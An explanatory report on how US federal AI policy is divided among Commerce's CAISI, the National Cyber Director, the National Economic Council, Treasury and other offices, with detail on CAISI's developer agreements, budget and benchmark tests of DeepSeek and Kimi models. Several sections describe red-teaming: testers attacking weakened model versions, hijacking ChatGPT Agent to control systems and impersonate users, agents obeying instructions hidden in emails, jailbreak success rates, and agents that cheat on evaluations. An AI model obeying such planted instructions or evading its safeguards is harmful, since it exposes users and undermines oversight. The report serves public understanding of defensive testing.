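# How US federal AI policy is divided between Commerce's CAISI, the National Cyber Director, the National Economic Council and Treasury

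## The offices involved and where their authority comes from

No single US federal agency is in charge of artificial intelligence. A dozen or so offices share the work, and most of them existed long before AI models became a concern. Four are most relevant to this report. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests AI models. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, and the National Economic Council (NEC) does the same for economic policy. The Treasury Department runs the government's finances and has long been responsible for the security of banks and markets.

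A federal office needs a legal basis for what it does. Congress passes statutes that give powers to a particular official, such as the Secretary of Commerce. The president can issue an executive order, a written instruction to agencies, to direct how they use the powers they already have, but the order cannot create new ones. Congress has passed no law that requires a developer to get federal approval before releasing an AI model. Much of the relevant law it has passed is in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which became law over President Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. The act set the AI mission of CAISI's parent agency, created the National Cyber Director, and set out the duties of departments that, like Treasury, look after the security of an industry.

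### CAISI

CAISI sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency for measurement and standards. NIST's AI statute, 15 U.S.C. § 278h-1, directs the institute to advance standards, guidelines and testing methods for AI. Its director may support research, produce data sets, sign research agreements and set up testbeds, which are controlled settings for testing how a system fails or how an attacker could break it. The standards are all voluntary. The statute does not require developers to hand over models, and it does not mention CAISI.

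The centre's own mandate comes from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick made it industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI, with six tasks:

- help write security guidelines and voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or help with biological and chemical weapons;
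- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries;
- look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in adversaries' systems;
- work out evaluation methods with other agencies;
- represent US interests abroad against foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome.

CAISI's role covers only unclassified testing, which leaves classified testing to other agencies. The Commerce Secretary assigned this role by announcement, so a later secretary can withdraw it the same way. Bill text from the Senate Commerce Committee would prevent that by writing the centre into the NIST Act.

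The Biden administration founded the unit in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. It became CAISI on 3 June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The rest of this report uses "CAISI" for the whole period since June 2025. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI in general, whereas researchers use it to mean a machine far more capable than people. Agencies must use the administration's term under an order of 29 September 2026, which the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* describes.

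The center gained no new powers when it was renamed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 list of mandates almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

CAISI has no permanent head. In July, NIST announced that Arvind Raman had been confirmed as its director (NIST, 2026), and he became CAISI's acting director later that month, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The centre is tiny by federal standards. It is allocated $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and Britain's equivalent has more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI can ask a company for a model, test it and report what it finds, but Transformer wrote in July 2026 that nobody in the government or at the AI companies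 has a legal duty to listen.

### The National Cyber Director

Congress created ONCD by law because the White House post that preceded it had been easy to abolish. President George W. Bush put a cybersecurity coordinator in the White House, President Obama kept the post, and the first Trump administration eliminated it in 2018. According to Frazier's *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (2026), an expert panel called the Cyberspace Solarium Commission argued in 2020 that the job should be established by statute, and Congress agreed. A president can still ignore the office but cannot abolish it without Congress.

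The National Cyber Director, who needs Senate confirmation, is by law the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy. Sean Cairncross has held the post since August 2025. Frazier puts the office's size at 85 full-time employees, based on the president's budget request, while Horizon's June 2026 guide, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, puts it at a few dozen. The director leads the coordination of national cyber strategy and reviews agencies' cybersecurity budgets, but can only advise on them. For example, the director can object to how the Energy Department plans to spend its security money but cannot block the spending.

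### The National Economic Council

The NEC has a weaker legal basis. President Clinton created it by Executive Order 12835 in January 1993, and any later president could reshape or dissolve it with another order. Formally, it is a council of cabinet secretaries chaired by the president, but in practice the name refers to the White House staff who serve it, a few dozen people at most under past presidents. Trump appointed Kevin Hassett as director in January 2025, a post that does not require Senate confirmation.

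Clinton's executive order gave the National Economic Council (NEC) four functions: coordinating economic policy-making, coordinating economic advice to the president, checking that policies match the president's goals, and monitoring how agencies carry them out. None of these is regulatory. The order also left the Treasury Secretary as the executive branch's senior economic official, so even on economic policy the NEC runs the process but does not outrank the Treasury. The NEC matters to AI policy mainly through its work on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

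### Treasury and the lead agencies

Treasury, by contrast, is a cabinet department. Congress created it in 1789, and it has tens of thousands of employees, most of them at the Internal Revenue Service. Scott Bessent heads it. Its statutes cover taxes, public debt, sanctions and money laundering. Under some of them, it can issue binding orders, such as freezing a foreign hacker's assets and forbidding Americans to deal with that person. It cannot take comparable action against an AI developer just for building a dangerous model.

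Treasury is involved in AI security through a less familiar role, as the lead agency for financial services. The government divides critical infrastructure, such as power, water, hospitals and banks, into 16 sectors and gives each a lead agency, formally a "sector risk management agency". The Energy Department leads for energy, for example, and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. A lead agency assesses its sector's risks, passes on warnings about threats and helps when an attack comes. Treasury's Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection does this work and, according to Horizon, also encourages banks to adopt baseline protections.

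As the financial sector's lead agency, Treasury can encourage companies to act but has no general power to command them. The Federal Reserve and other regulators supervise banks. One of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, sits inside Treasury, but the law bars the secretary from delaying or blocking its rules. The lead role does give Treasury a standing reason to call bank executives together and a claim to be involved whenever a new technology threatens the financial system. Bessent has stretched that claim well past finance, to critical infrastructure in general.

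### The other offices

Commerce also houses the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, the legal restrictions on giving foreigners access to a product or technology. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can require a licence and penalise a company that goes without one. Most of its AI work has concerned chips, though since June 2026 Commerce has applied the same controls to an AI model. CAISI answers to the same secretary but lacks BIS's power to forbid and can only make requests.

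The National Security Agency (NSA) is the signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency of the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, also commands US Cyber Command and oversees the security of classified and military networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, not to be confused with CAISI), part of the Department of Homeland Security, does the equivalent job for civilian networks. CISA can issue directives that civilian agencies must obey, but a power company or a bank can usually decline its advice. It also coordinates risk management across all 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

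Congress established the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House science office, in 1976 to advise the president. Its director, Michael Kratsios, is also Trump's science adviser, and in that role he was given 60 days to draft a legal definition of super intelligence, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The State Department conducts diplomacy and runs Pax Silica, a coalition of countries that aims to secure the AI supply chain. As of June 2026 its secretary, Marco Rubio, was also acting national security adviser, which gave the department more say in the White House than its formal AI tasks alone would give it.

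The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), Jay Clayton, sets priorities for the intelligence agencies, a statutory duty that the White House's *Executive Order 14086* (2022) restates. Clayton also leads the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's role on the task force comes from the president and has little to do with his statutory duty as DNI.

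| Office | Legal source | Main power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | NIST's AI statute; the Commerce Secretary's direction of June 2025 | Tests models under voluntary agreements | Cannot compel developers or agencies |
| ONCD | Defence authorization act for 2021 | Advises the president; coordinates cyber strategy; reviews cyber budgets | Cannot direct agencies or block their spending |
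| NEC | Executive Order 12835 (1993) | Manages economic advice to the president | No power to regulate; the president can abolish it |
| Treasury | Finance, tax and sanctions statutes; lead-agency duties in the 2021 act | Imposes sanctions; convenes and warns the financial sector | No general power over AI developers |
| BIS | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Requires licences for foreign access | Does not govern purely domestic use |
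| NSA | Defence and intelligence law; presidential directives | Technical expertise; security of classified and military networks | No general power over private companies |
| CISA | Homeland-security and information-security statutes | Binding directives to civilian agencies | Mostly advisory towards private companies |
| OSTP | Science-policy act of 1976 | Advises on science; coordinates research policy | Cannot direct agencies |
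| State | Foreign-affairs statutes; the president's diplomatic powers | Negotiates with other governments | No regulatory role at home |
| DNI | National Security Act | Sets intelligence priorities | No power to regulate AI companies |

### Why a coordinator cannot command

Deciding, advising and coordinating are different roles that are easy to confuse. An office decides when it uses a legal power, as when Commerce imposes a licence requirement. It advises when it recommends something to the person who decides, who may ignore it. It coordinates when it runs the process leading to a decision by calling meetings, circulating drafts, collecting objections and referring disputes to more senior officials. Presidents also often tell one office to "consult" another, which gives the second office only a right to be heard.

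Coordinating offices cannot command agencies because Congress gives the relevant powers to other officials. It gives authority over export licences to the Commerce Secretary and authority over sanctions to the president, who has delegated most of it to Treasury. Cabinet secretaries answer to the president, not to the president's staff, so if Treasury refuses a request from the National Cyber Director, the director's only real recourse is to persuade the president to step in. Congress sometimes makes this limit explicit. Under the U.S. Code (2018), the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, is to "coordinate, without assuming operational authority" the response to foreign influence campaigns.

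When ONCD was new, John Costello and Mark Montgomery, two scholars of the office, wrote that its director has "few authorities independent of those already vested in the president", in a passage that Frazier quotes. By contrast, Congress gave the US Trade Representative, another official in the president's executive office, "primary responsibility" for trade policy and made that official the country's chief trade negotiator. Frazier wants similar wording for cybersecurity. That would settle who leads, but it would not give the director another department's legal powers.

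### Four kinds of power

Legal authority only partly determines which office's view prevails. The outcomes of the cases in later sections depend on four kinds of power, and an office can have a lot of one but little of the others.

Statutory authority is the most durable of the four, and the only one that can bind a company against its will. It stays in place when a secretary resigns or falls out of favour. It is also narrow, because officials have to apply laws that Congress wrote for older problems. Export control law, for example, was not written to cover chatbots.

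A president can assign a task to an office faster than Congress can pass a statute. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025), an unofficial copy of the administration's July 2025 AI strategy, consists largely of recommended actions, many with a lead office. Under the plan, CAISI was to evaluate Chinese models for censorship, and Treasury was to clarify when employers could reimburse AI training tax-free. In a June 2026 executive order, Trump gave Treasury a leading part in the security testing of frontier models, those at or near the most capable level of their time, and left NIST with only a right to be consulted. Treasury needed no new statute for this. A president can withdraw a task just as quickly, and the task compels no developer unless an existing law already does.

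An office's influence also depends on money and technical staff. Testing whether a model can break into a network takes people with that skill, computing power and, for some tests, secret facilities. The NSA has one of the largest pools of such people in government, which makes it a natural candidate for testing work regardless of its formal role. CAISI is small but well regarded, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. CISA has authority over civilian agencies, but Horizon reported in June 2026 that it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. The agency was by then preparing to hire again, according to *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

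Personal access to the president is the source of authority that is hardest to document, and possibly the most important. Wiles runs no agency and administers no AI statute, but she can bring a question to Trump. Bessent does not oversee AI testing, but Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Amazon went to him with safety concerns about the AI company Anthropic. The same article names Ryan Baasch of the NEC as the aide carrying on the agenda of David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Much of this comes from unnamed Axios sources, some of whom presumably favor one side. Their account of friction between Bessent and Cairncross, for example, appears alongside an on-the-record White House statement that the two work closely together.

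## How Commerce built a centre for testing AI models

### The AI Safety Institute

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that assigned much of the work to the Commerce Department. On 1 November, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain for an international summit on AI safety, the department announced that NIST would run a new U.S. AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department (2023) said the institute would help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and would provide places for researchers to study new risks.

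Biden's order used the Defense Production Act to make companies training the largest models share some safety test results with the government, as Goldman recounts in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026). The Act, a 1950 law, lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. The institute itself never had the power to compel developers. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement but left the institute in place.

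Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. By the order's first anniversary, the Commerce Department had staffed the institute and formed an AI safety consortium of about 280 members.

### What changed in 2025

Kelly left shortly after Trump's inauguration. In June 2025 Lutnick gave the institute a new name, without the word "safety", and the six tasks listed in the previous section. He told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". The new tasks left out the earlier work on authenticating AI-generated content. They included assessing adversaries' AI systems, tracking international competition and opposing foreign regulation, which had not been among the institute's founding purposes. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these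 standards," Lutnick said in the Commerce Department's statement, although the institute's standards were already voluntary.

The centre stayed inside NIST, kept its ties with developers and continued to test American models before release. Goldman writes that the Trump administration presents testing more as a response to immediate national security threats, and less as a matter of AI ethics and existential danger, than Biden's did.

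The AI Action Plan of July 2025 made the centre's job much bigger. By the count in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, the White House used the plan to give CAISI seventeen tasks. Besides the evaluations of Chinese models, the text that AGORA reproduces has CAISI:

- publish guidelines to help federal agencies run their own evaluations of AI systems;
- bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare evaluation methods;
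- work with DARPA, the military's advanced research agency, on ways to understand AI systems, control them and protect them from attack;
- help organise a hackathon in which academics look for weaknesses in AI systems;
- help collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, alongside the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and White House offices.

CAISI also had to work with leading American developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). The plan provided no funding, because only Congress can appropriate money.

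### Agreements with developers

CAISI cannot require companies to share their models, so it depends on them to volunteer. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to agree, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would get access to its major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements. Jackson notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) that these memoranda are not legally binding.

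On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with announced agreements to five. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies the older agreements as those with Anthropic and OpenAI.

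According to NIST, the agreements now allow CAISI to evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and carry out related research. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and testing can happen in classified settings. NIST did not say which clauses had changed. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models not yet released to the public.

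CAISI often receives models from developers with the safeguards weakened or removed, because testers learn little from a model that refuses every dangerous request about what it could do for someone who got around the refusals. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the most detailed public description of this access. Anthropic gave both organisations several versions of its models, from completely unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on a less protected version and then refine it against more protected ones.

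The testers also received prototypes of Anthropic's safety filters, documents on how the filters worked and where they had failed before, and the detailed rules on what the models must refuse. They could see the filters' scores for each exchange and use them to judge how close an attack had come to succeeding. The testers and Anthropic were in touch every day during critical phases.

Ordinary outside researchers rarely get anything like this, but each company decides how much to share. Companies have reasons to share more. Anthropic says governments bring expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and the study of likely attackers, and a company gets a chance to fix a weakness before a criminal finds it.

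### One evaluation from access to repair

One example is the July 2025 test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, including on sites where the user has logged in. An agent like this is riskier than a chatbot because someone who takes control of it can act as the user.

OpenAI gave CAISI early access to the product. A team with experience in both cybersecurity and AI agents used the access to learn how the system was built. After the public release, the team red-teamed the product, attacking it as a hostile outsider would.

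The team found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, using the agent itself to help find them. At first it thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. It later found that combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent got past those protections about half the time. A skilled attacker could then have controlled the computer systems the agent had access to during that session and impersonated the user on other websites.

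CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day, according to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published on 12 September 2025. On 25 September, NIST published a short notice that refers readers to the companies' own posts for details.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in a day. However, the testers were probing a product already on the market, so early access had not been enough to catch the problem before release. The public also learned the details from OpenAI, which had good reason to publicise such a quick fix. A company that responded slowly would have less reason to disclose the flaw.

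Government testers also found a general way to get harmful requests past Anthropic's filters, and the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness.

### What CAISI tests for

CAISI divides its work among six small teams, which NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes:

| Team | What it does |
|---|---|
| Cyber | Measures how well models find software flaws, write code to exploit them and automate hacking work |
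| Chem/Bio | Measures chemical and biological abilities, such as predicting and designing biological molecules |
| Agent Security | Looks for ways to hijack agents, corrupt their training data or talk them out of their safeguards |
| Frontier Assessment | Compares American and foreign models, works with developers on pre-release tests and briefs officials |
| Applied Systems | Studies AI in real use, including whether it makes people more productive |
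| Partnerships | Manages agreements with developers and works on guidelines and voluntary standards |

The Cyber and Chem/Bio teams measure the harm a model could help someone do to others. Agent Security deals with attacks on the AI system itself, as in the ChatGPT Agent case. A weak model is little help to a hacker, but it may still be easy to hijack.

CAISI also tests foreign models, and it needs no agreement with the developer to test a model that anyone can download. It has assessed several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as well as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Its researchers also study the tests, because a bad test can make a dangerous model look harmless. They check whether common benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, and the centre's research blog has covered AI agents that cheat on evaluations, according to NIST.

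On 27 July 2026, NIST unveiled a separate platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley, in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026), describes it as providing exclusive data to grade models' performance in select areas. It is meant to measure how well a model does a job, so a high grade reflects well on the developer, whereas a high score on one of CAISI's hacking tests is a cause for concern. CAISI's work overlaps somewhat with the platform's, since its Applied Systems team also studies how useful AI is at work.

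### Work with NSA and the Energy Department

CAISI knows how to test AI models, but other agencies know more about weapons, spying and military networks. In November 2024 the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce to bring these agencies together. The taskforce includes members from the NSA and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. According to NIST, taskforce members regularly give feedback on CAISI's evaluations.

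NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations, according to reporting that Horizon cites. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, but some tests need secret information, such as which flaws in foreign networks American spies already know about. Developers' agreements with CAISI allow classified testing, and NSA has the staff and facilities for it.

The Energy Department's laboratories run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and were the first places to host frontier models in classified settings, Horizon reports. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain nuclear weapons and also have deep expertise in chemical and biological weapons. It would be very expensive for CAISI to build these resources itself.

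Developers can also go to the Energy Department directly. Anthropic developed a filter for nuclear misuse with the department's National Nuclear Security Administration and applied it to conversations with its Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. Lutnick's examples of risks for CAISI to focus on did not include nuclear weapons, although the list was not exhaustive. In mid-2025, when CAISI's future was uncertain, Kratsios named the Energy Department as one place that could evaluate AI's chemical, biological and nuclear risks, so the department's laboratories are possible replacements for the centre as well as partners.

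### Outside evaluators and DualChem

CAISI also relies on companies that build tests. In February 2025 it announced a cooperative research and development agreement with Scale AI, which builds testing systems for governments and businesses. Under such an agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment to joint research but cannot pay its partner, which suits a centre with very little money.

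DualChem, the partnership's first benchmark (a standardised test for AI models), came out on 28 October 2026, about 20 months later. It has 600 questions on dual-use chemistry, which can serve both harmless and harmful ends. The questions cover areas such as designing molecules and the procedures for making them. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The government picked chemistry when Scale asked where to start, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

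Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise and refuse. DualChem uses realistic questions whose purpose is unclear. A student and a would-be poisoner might ask the same thing about a chemical process, and the model has to judge whether to answer.

Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on the benchmark. On average, they answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of experts. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered anyway. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern.

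The results suggest that the models' safeguards work poorly on ambiguous questions. They are weaker evidence of how much a model would help an actual poisoner, because the scores in FedScoop's report measure the models' answers. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, said the team wanted to study how much "uplift" a novice could get, meaning help beyond what that person already knows. To measure uplift directly, researchers would have to compare people who use a model with similar people who do not, preferably on practical work.

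Scale and CAISI keep the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. A model trained on a test's questions can score well without having the skill being tested. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said governments need their own tests for this reason, and that the company could easily repeat the exercise in other fields. Scale would benefit from more of this work, so Fenkell is not a neutral judge of how much the government needs.

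CAISI has other outside partners. In March, NIST (2026) described a research collaboration meant to support CAISI's work on AI security and on measuring how AI affects productivity.

### Staff

Few people understand both frontier AI and either hacking or biology, and AI companies can pay them far more than the government can. In its December 2025 recruitment notice, CAISI sought software engineers, AI researchers, cybersecurity and biosecurity experts, computational biologists and measurement specialists. Applicants could take a federal job, come as guest researchers or work with the centre through a non-profit.

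CAISI advertises itself as a startup within government and has offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco, close to OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees must be US citizens, which excludes many of the researchers at American AI companies. According to NIST's careers page, none of the six teams was hiring by 30 September 2026, less than a year after the recruitment drive. The centre has also lost staff, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November.

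CAISI's testers broke an OpenAI product, but the company has publicly argued for giving the centre a larger role in evaluations. An AI company may prefer a voluntary civilian tester to an intelligence agency or a regulator.

### Money and what it can buy

The Associated Press reported that CAISI's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. That implies a British budget of around $80 million, although Britain has a much smaller AI industry. The administration's critics are not alone in this complaint. According to Goldman, the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, also considers CAISI underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad.

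The money comes from the spending law that Congress passed in January 2026. In the statement accompanying the law, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

As an illustration, if each technical employee costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, $10 million covers 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. This shows why CAISI relies on developers for access, other agencies for secret facilities and companies like Scale for new tests.

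CAISI carried out more than 40 evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026, or about two a month. Even a unit of this size can examine the most important new models from a handful of developers in a few areas of risk, find serious flaws and assess the leading Chinese models.

CAISI cannot test every model, or every update to models it has already tested. It also cannot closely follow what happens once millions of people use a model with their own software and data. Rob van der Veer, a software security specialist quoted by Goldman, supports testing models but warns that they will remain fragile however much anyone tests them, so the systems around them must be able to handle their failures.

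More money would not solve every problem. Gary McGraw, who heads a non-profit that studies machine-learning security, told Goldman that many of the risks are hidden inside the models, where only the developers can manage them. Even with more testers, CAISI would still need a company's permission to look inside its models.

The administration itself proposed raising CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in its budget request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, according to Gates and Szakal in *NIST Budget Update* (2026). The $11.0 million is slightly more than the $10 million in the 2026 law. The extra money would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats, analysis of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The same request would cut the laboratory programmes of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, by about 14% as a whole, from $843.9 million to $729.2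 million. Even at $28 million, CAISI would have only about a third of the British institute's current budget.

Congress has not yet settled the amount. In April 2026 a group of House members urged appropriations leaders to fund NIST's AI work in full (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its spending bills on 12 November. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms. In early December 2026 the government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending, so CAISI cannot count on the increase until Congress passes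 a full-year bill.

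## What CAISI's published tests of Chinese models measured

Many of China's leading AI models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run a copy. The test scores below are for models available in a particular month, and developers in China and the US have released stronger ones since.

### DeepSeek, September 2025

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight.

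The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and other federal agencies. NIST's announcement does not give the number of private benchmarks. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself rather than using the company's online service.

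The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on eight benchmarks. The figures come from a December 2025 report in which CAISI added another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
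| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

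GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight, but only slightly on general knowledge. DeepSeek's main weakness was practical computer work. CAISI said in its summary that the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than V3.1. By the figures above, the lead was about 22% on SWE-Bench Verified and over 80% on each of the hacking tests.

CAISI also found that one American model did similar work for 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5-mini, a cheaper version of GPT-5.

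The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

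CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The test used 190 political questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The underlying rates are less dramatic than the ratio. Ticong puts the rate for DeepSeek's V3.1 at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for American models.

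### Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its test results five weeks later. CAISI judged that the model was the most capable from China when it was released, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

Censorship depended heavily on the language of the question. Kimi agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, and with 7% when it asked in English. CAISI had added questions since September, so these figures can't be compared with its earlier ones for DeepSeek. Kimi also had few users, with a tenth as many downloads a month after release as R1 had at the same point.

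### DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on 1 May. Seven of the nine benchmarks it used were public. The other two were PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a software tool in another programming language, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, and the ARC Prize Foundation shares the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with only a few outsiders. As with DualChem, the secrecy helps keep the questions out of developers' training data.

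CAISI ran V4 on rented cloud chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on one science test. For tasks where models act as agents, it gave every model the same simple software harness and a fixed limit on tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write.

| Benchmark (percentage solved, April 2026) | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
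|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (rewriting software; private) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; semi-private) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
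| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from a sample of the tasks. GPT-5.4 mini has no puzzle score because of technical problems during its run.

DeepSeek did better on cost this time. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare them, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI compared the cost of running each model on tasks that both solved, because the price per token can be misleading. DeepSeek charged more than OpenAI for new input ($1.74 per million tokens, against $0.75), but less for output and much less for input the model had already processed.

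The V4 report gives no results for hijacking, jailbreaks or censorship. Ten days later FAR.AI, an outside laboratory, published jailbreak results for V4 in *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026). The paper found that unskilled attackers could get past V4's safeguards 98 to 100% of the time in every area tested, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. A public jailbreak written for V4's predecessor still worked without changes.

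### From test scores to months

CAISI concluded that V4 trailed the American frontier by about eight months. To get there, it first had to combine very different tests into one score. It borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, in which the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

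p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

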